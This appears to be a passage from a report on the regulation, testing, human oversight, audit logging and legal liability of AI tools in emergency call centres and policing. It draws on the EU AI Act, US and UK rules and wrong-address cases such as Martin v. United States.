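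In its examples, the European Commission treats software as high-risk if it ranks 112 calls by urgency, or if it only listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency and prompts the call-taker. Seattle defends its nurse-line prompts by saying that a dispatcher makes the final decision, but that would probably not keep the software out of the high-risk category in Europe.

Transcription software is outside point 5(d), even if it picks out keywords, because it doesn't evaluate the call. This distinction may be hard to apply. Suppose two products both show the words "not breathing" in red, but one is sold to save callers from repeating themselves and the other to detect cardiac arrest. Only the second would clearly be high-risk, although a call-taker might react the same way to both. Software that writes "Elder Court" when the caller said "Alder Court" could also be outside the high-risk category,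 even though the mistake sends officers to the wrong house.

### Police tools inside and outside the category

Annex III also lists five kinds of AI used by police: systems that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim, act as lie detectors, evaluate the reliability of evidence, assess the risk of offending, or profile people during an investigation. A separate entry covers remote biometric identification, which includes searching for a face among many people without their involvement.

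The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* examples include a system that looks for suspects in missing-child cases by analysing which registered sex offenders live nearby, their movements and whom they have abused. The Commission considers this system high-risk. The examples also include software that checks whether a picture or recording is fake, which police might use on a kidnapper's proof of life.

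Number plate readers, gunshot detectors and software that scans camera footage for weapons are outside the police category. The Commission reasons that a plate reader identifies a vehicle, not a person. But a plate alert in Aurora and a false gun alert at Kenwood High School both led police to point guns at innocent people. Neither tool would have been high-risk under the Commission's examples. In Europe, data protection law and ordinary police law would still apply to such tools.

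Image enhancement is also outside, because the Commission sees it as helping an expert examine evidence rather than judging its reliability. That makes sense for software that brightens a dark picture, but less sense for software that invents the part of a face behind a mask.

### The oversight duties in Article 14

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a supplier must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

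- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

These duties cover whether staff know about the tool's errors and have the authority to refuse its advice. They don't expressly require that staff have enough time to check the advice or information from a source other than the tool. A call centre could train its staff well and give them a stop button, but allow only ten seconds per decision. A regulator could object because the Act requires oversight to suit the risks and the setting, but the centre would have no fixed minimum time to follow.

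The Act also bars anyone from acting on a remote biometric identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Its preamble, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows the person operating the system to be one of them and suggests that an automatic log of both confirmations could be enough.

EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, border control, migration and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A country could therefore exempt the police searches in which a false match can lead to an arrest. Even where the rule applies, it doesn't require the second person to look for different evidence. Two officers could separately agree that Angela Lipps resembled the woman in Fargo without finding out that she was in Tennessee.

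### Looking for an abducted person with live face recognition

The Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except in targeted searches for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the rule, *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, sets out the conditions.

The exception is available only in countries that have passed their own law permitting it. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an urgent case, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, police must stop at once and delete the data and results.

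Suppose a man abducts a girl at 4 p.m. and police want to look for her face on cameras at the city's railway stations. If they start at 4.30, they have until 4.30 the next day to apply for authorisation. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, not to identify everyone who walks past. Police need separate grounds to search for the kidnapper's face. He must be suspected of an offence that is on the Act's list, which includes kidnapping, and that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

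Police must assess the system's effect on people's rights before an emergency arises. The urgency rule lets them postpone registering the system in an EU database, but not the assessment. A force that has never done one can't lawfully begin a live search when a child disappears.

If the camera system flags the girl at the station, officers can go there to look for her, but they can't lawfully arrest the man beside her on that report alone. The Act forbids basing any decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output.

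This ban does not cover searches of recorded footage. From December 2027, police will generally need approval for such searches within 48 hours, except when they are first identifying a suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. Many searches like the one in Lipps's case could fall within that exception. Even then, the law will prohibit adverse decisions based only on the match.

### Dates after the 2026 amendments

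Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The limits on live face recognition, and a duty concerning staff's knowledge of AI |
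| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the systems listed in Annex III, including emergency-call and police systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in certain regulated products, such as some medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

An AI system in use at a call centre before December 2027 generally has to meet the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. However, a system intended for public authorities, such as a triage tool in a public control room, must comply by August 2030 even if it hasn't changed. Other older systems have no final deadline. Suppliers often replace the language model inside a product, so many disputes may be about whether a new model counts as a significant change.

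The Omnibus also weakened a duty already in force, which required organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Organisations now have to take measures to support that knowledge, a requirement that is easier to satisfy with a short course.

### What binds American call centres and police

In the United States, the rules depend on who uses the AI. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, binds federal agencies such as the FBI, but not city police forces or county 911 centres. It classes AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce safeguards for such AI, including testing before use, continued monitoring, trained staff and a way for people to challenge decisions. They were to stop using high-impact AI that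 didn't comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

The accuracy rules for wireless 911 calls bind phone companies but don't cover software that later turns a caller's words into an address. CISA offers call centres only advice. Its March 2025 sheet recommends an implementation plan, a data inventory, encryption and a risk assessment covering access and cybersecurity. It doesn't recommend an error rate or an accuracy test. It also reports that AI translation and transcription help New Orleans and other centres process calls accurately and "70% faster", but gives no figure for translation errors.

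Some state laws do bind local police:

- **Virginia** adopted a plate-reader law in 2025. Before stopping a vehicle because of an alert, an officer must either have independent grounds for suspicion or confirm that the plate or vehicle matches the database entry. That comparison would have exposed the error in Aurora.
- **Maryland** has barred police since October 2024 from using a face match as the only basis for probable cause. They need additional evidence obtained independently.
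- **California** has required police since January 2026 to disclose when AI helped write a report. They must also keep the first AI draft and a record of who used the software.

None of these three laws covers software that ranks emergency calls.

Professional standards fill part of the gap. NENA's answering-time standard and the quality standard it produced with APCO International are voluntary unless a state or a contract makes them compulsory. The 2015 quality standard recommends reviewing a random sample of at least 2% of calls. It was designed for human call-takers, whose mistakes vary from person to person. Software can make the same mistake on every call that mentions a certain street, so a centre may also need to search its records for that street.

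### What binds British police

In Britain, much of the specific guidance on police AI is advisory. The College of Policing publishes national guidance, Authorised Professional Practice, which covers live face recognition. Officers are expected to consider it but can depart from it with good reason. The police chiefs' Covenant for Using AI in Policing, adopted in 2023, sets out principles but no penalties.

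General laws on data protection, human rights and equality bind the police, and a court has used them to require testing. In 2020, in a case brought by Cardiff resident Ed Bridges, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police's trials of live face recognition were unlawful, partly because the force had left officers too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The force had also failed to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier considered its training data confidential, but the court held that this did not excuse the force from its own duty. A control room buying a triage tool might face the same problem if the supplier refuses to release test results broken down by callers' accents.

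In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a specific law for police face recognition. Such a law might not settle how forces should test call-ranking tools, because those tools raise different questions.

### Four stages of testing

Neither the EU's high-risk category nor the American guidance specifies how many calls a call centre should test. A sensible testing sequence starts where mistakes can't hurt anyone, then gradually exposes callers to the assistant.

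The centre first runs the software on recorded calls and compares its output with what crews later found. Staff can include many rare emergencies, such as kidnappings, and repeat the test after every update. The supplier must not have used these calls to train the software, because the software could then do better on them than on new calls.

The next stage is **silent running**, in which the software processes live calls but nobody handling them sees its output. This adds current slang, new street names and bad phone connections to the test. When the software and a call-taker disagree, a reviewer should use what the crew found to decide which was right. The reviewer also needs to check a random sample of calls on which they agreed, because both may have got the same address wrong.

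Silent running can't fully test an assistant that talks with callers, because what a caller says next depends on what the assistant has just said. Staff can instead call the assistant and act out emergencies, preferably with volunteers who speak the area's languages. Silent running also can't show how call-takers respond to prompts. In Copenhagen, software outperformed dispatchers on recorded calls, but showing dispatchers its alerts made no clear difference to their performance.

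**Limited use** tests that response. A centre might start with one type of call on day shifts, when a supervisor can listen. It could show prompts on a random half of eligible calls and compare them with the other half. It should decide in advance what result would justify wider use, because people who have spent months installing a system may be reluctant to call the results disappointing.

The fourth stage, **continued audit**, lasts as long as the centre uses the software. Each stage should use the same four measures, so that staff can see whether performance changes.

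| Measure | How to calculate it | What a careless version hides |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-address rate | Cases in which the software's address would have sent help to the wrong place, divided by cases with a known true location | Wrong addresses that a call-taker corrected before dispatch |
| Missed emergencies | Emergencies that the software did not flag or transfer, divided by all emergencies | A high miss rate, if the centre divides by all calls |
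| Results by language and accent | The other measures, calculated separately for each group | Poor results for a small group inside a good average |
| Time to human handover | Time from the first sign of an emergency until a person speaks to the caller | A few very long waits inside a short average |

Suppose 95 callers reach a person in 10 seconds and five wait 200 seconds. The average wait is less than 20 seconds, but one of the five may be with someone who has stopped breathing. The centre should therefore report the longest waits as well as the average.

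### How much a clean record proves

A supplier may say that its software made no mistakes in testing. How reassuring this is depends on the number of calls. Suppose the software fails on a fraction *p* of calls. The chance that one call goes right is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* independent calls all go right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

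(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and the result is known as the rule of three. After 300 calls without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a centre needs about 30,000 calls without a failure.

The Ohio centre that took 670,000 calls in 2024 would receive 30,000 in 16 days, but a centre with 50,000 calls a year would need about seven months. Checking 30,000 calls at three minutes each would take 1,500 hours of staff time. Small centres could share the work, although a test on one county's street names gives little evidence of how well an assistant would handle another's.

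New Orleans reported that its software had processed every audited call properly. Even if "properly" meant that the software missed no emergencies, an audit of 1,000 calls would not rule out a failure rate of 3 in 1,000 across all calls.

The calculation for missed emergencies has to count only emergency calls. Suppose 1% of callers to a non-emergency line have a real emergency. A test of 30,000 calls then includes about 300 emergencies. Even if the software catches them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. The same problem arises with languages. If 600 of the 30,000 callers speak Nepali and all their calls go well, the failure rate for Nepali speakers could still be as high as 1 in 200.

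The test calls must also be independent and representative. Neither 30,000 replays of one recording nor 30,000 calls about the same storm count as 30,000 independent tests. Tests on quiet daytime calls can't show how well an assistant handles a caller who is hiding and whispering.

If one call fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate becomes about 4.7/*n*, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 calls. With two failures it takes about 63,000. The centre should set the number of test calls beforehand, because testers who can stop whenever the figures look good will sometimes approve bad software by luck. If the supplier repairs a fault during the test, the count should start again with the new version.

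Even one failure in 10,000 calls may be too many. At that rate, the Ohio centre would have 67 failures a year, and American centres as a whole, which receive roughly 240 million calls a year, would have about 24,000. Whether this is acceptable depends on the consequences of each failure and how often staff make the same mistakes without the software.

### Continued audit and a rule for stopping

Software can get worse after a good test because the supplier may update it, a new housing estate may add unfamiliar street names, or staff may start checking it less carefully. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose that hospitals monitor such changes by grouping tasks that use the same ability of a model. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model for three kinds of summary, and each occasionally leaves something out. Staff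 have to combine the errors from all three to notice that they occur when the input is too long.

A call centre could have the same problem if it uses one model to summarise calls, radio traffic and old case files. Two omissions a month in each type of summary might look like chance, but six across all three with the same cause would justify an investigation. Kellogg and colleagues also suggest that automated tools screen large numbers of outputs and that people review the ones flagged. A call centre should also have people review a random sample of the rest. Kellogg and colleagues made their proposal for healthcare, and they acknowledge that suitable error thresholds have yet to be worked out.

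A centre can still choose a threshold in advance. Suppose it accepts a wrong-address rate of 1 in 1,000 and checks 1,000 random calls each week. It would expect one error a week and might decide to suspend the tool if it finds five or more in a single week. If the rate stays at 1 in 1,000, chance alone would trigger a suspension about once in five years. If the rate rises to 1 in 200, the centre has a 56% chance of suspending the tool in the first week and an 81% chance of doing so within two.

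If an assistant prevents a caller in danger from reaching a person, the centre should take it off that type of call without waiting for the weekly count, and keep it off until someone understands why it failed. A named manager on every shift needs the authority to do this without asking the supplier.

A control room can stop using an AI tool only if its staff can manage without it. Kellogg and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode workers' skills, and recommend that workers regularly practise important tasks without it. A control room could do this by switching off its address suggestions for one shift a month. It also needs enough people to answer calls without the tool, which will be hard for a centre that bought the software because it was short of staff.

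### Records needed to reconstruct a wrong dispatch

After officers go to the wrong address, an investigator has to find out which step failed. In the case of the caller at 40 Alder Court, the centre would need to keep:

- the recording and the software's original transcript, with times
- the software's version and settings that night
- the phone's location reading, with its radius, age and source
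- the text sent to the address lookup, the result and any alternatives
- what appeared on the call-taker's screen, and what the call-taker changed
- the dispatcher's message to the officers, and the time at which each unit received any correction
- where the emergency really was.

If the recording has "Alder" and the transcript has "Elder", speech recognition failed. If the transcript is right but the map point is on Elder Court, the address lookup failed. If the screen showed a warning that the call-taker dismissed, the investigator should ask how many false warnings had appeared that week. Running the software again later can't replace these records, because an updated version may get the address right.

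The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and their users to keep any logs they control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the logs must include when someone used the system, which database it searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. Six months may be too short, because Lipps sued about 14 months after her arrest, and people injured by American federal employees normally have two years to file a claim. A centre should keep its records for at least as long as someone can sue, and longer once it knows that something went wrong.

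### Martin v. United States

Before dawn one day in October 2017, an FBI SWAT team raided the wrong house in suburban Atlanta. The agents had warrants for a suspected gang member's home nearby. They broke down the front door, set off a flash-bang grenade and pointed guns at Trina Martin and her partner, Toi Cliatt, while Martin's seven-year-old son, Gabe, was in the house. When the agents realised their mistake, they apologised and left for the right house.

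The team leader later said that his personal GPS device had led him to the wrong address (Stars and Stripes, 2025). Ballotpedia's *Martin v. United States (2025)* notes that the two houses looked similar. The agents could have discovered the error in seconds, since the street sign had a different name from the one they were looking for (The Washington Times, 2025). They also didn't notice the address on the mailbox, according to The Tifton Gazette's *U.S. Supreme Court sides with victims of botched FBI raid* (2025).

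Institute for Justice's *Unanimous Supreme Court Victory! For Victims Of FBI Wrong-House Raid* (2025), an account by the family's lawyers, says the raid leader threw the device away before anyone could analyse it. He may have entered the address wrongly, the map may have put the address in the wrong place, or the device may have taken him close to the right house and he then picked the wrong one. A saved record of the destination and route could have shown which of these happened.

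The FBI refused to pay for the harm, according to Good Morning America. The family sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which the Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025) describes as a way to seek compensation for injuries caused by federal employees at work. A trial court ruled for the government, and the federal appeals court in Atlanta agreed.

On 12 June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the case to continue. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Martin v. United States* (2025) summarises the Court's two rulings. The first helped the family. The appeal court had let the government defeat claims based on Georgia law by relying on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which gives federal law priority over state law. The Supreme Court held that the clause is no defence here, because Congress itself had made the government answerable under state law.

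The second ruling helped the government. The "discretionary function" exception protects the government from claims over official choices that involve policy judgement. Congress has allowed people to sue over assaults and false arrests by federal officers, and the appeal court had held that this provision also overrides the exception. The Supreme Court disagreed, so the exception could still bar the family's claims.

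The Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeal court to decide whether choosing a route to a house, or failing to read its number, is the kind of choice the exception protects. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that there is reason to think the exception doesn't cover a raid on the wrong house. When the court ruled, nearly eight years after the raid, the family had still received no compensation.

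The remaining question affects how agencies write their procedures. An employee who disobeys a specific, compulsory instruction isn't exercising a protected choice. If the FBI had required its team leaders to read the house number aloud before entry, the family would have had a stronger case. The appeal court had rejected their negligence claims partly because the FBI had no detailed rules for preparing such a raid. An agency that worries mainly about lawsuits may therefore prefer vague guidance, even though a compulsory check would prevent more wrong entries.

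### Who else can be liable

*Martin* concerns the federal government. In claims against local American police, the officer, the city and the software supplier can each blame somebody else.

An officer is usually protected from claims unless the conduct violated a clearly established right. Colorado's law allows claims without that protection, but an appeals court still overturned Ruby Johnson's award. A city is liable for its officers' constitutional violations only if the injured person shows that the city's own policy, custom or poor training caused the harm. Fargo has admitted that it lacked a policy and training on face recognition. This may help Lipps, but she would still have to show that it led to her arrest.

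Many states allow claims against 911 centres and their staff only for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, not for ordinary mistakes. A supplier may be liable for a defective product or for breaking its contract, but it can argue that the centre ignored the supplier's instructions or that a call-taker approved the address. The contract should state who pays if the software fails and require the supplier to preserve its own logs.

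In England and Wales, liability for a mishandled emergency call can depend on which service made the mistake. In August 2009 Joanna Michael rang 999 from her home in Cardiff and said that her former partner had threatened to return and kill her. Her mobile call went to neighbouring Gwent Police, whose call-taker did not mention a threat to kill when passing it to South Wales Police. South Wales Police gave the call a lower priority, and her former partner killed her before officers arrived. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that her family could not sue the police for negligence, though their human rights claim could go to trial. If software left such a threat out of a summary, a negligence claim against the police might also fail. However, the Court of Appeal held in *Kent v Griffiths* in 2000 that an ambulance service can owe a duty to a particular patient once it accepts the call.

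The AI Act doesn't create its own right to compensation, but a separate EU directive treats software as a product for which its maker can be liable without proof of negligence. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A supplier that keeps no record of how its software produced an address may therefore find the case harder to defend.
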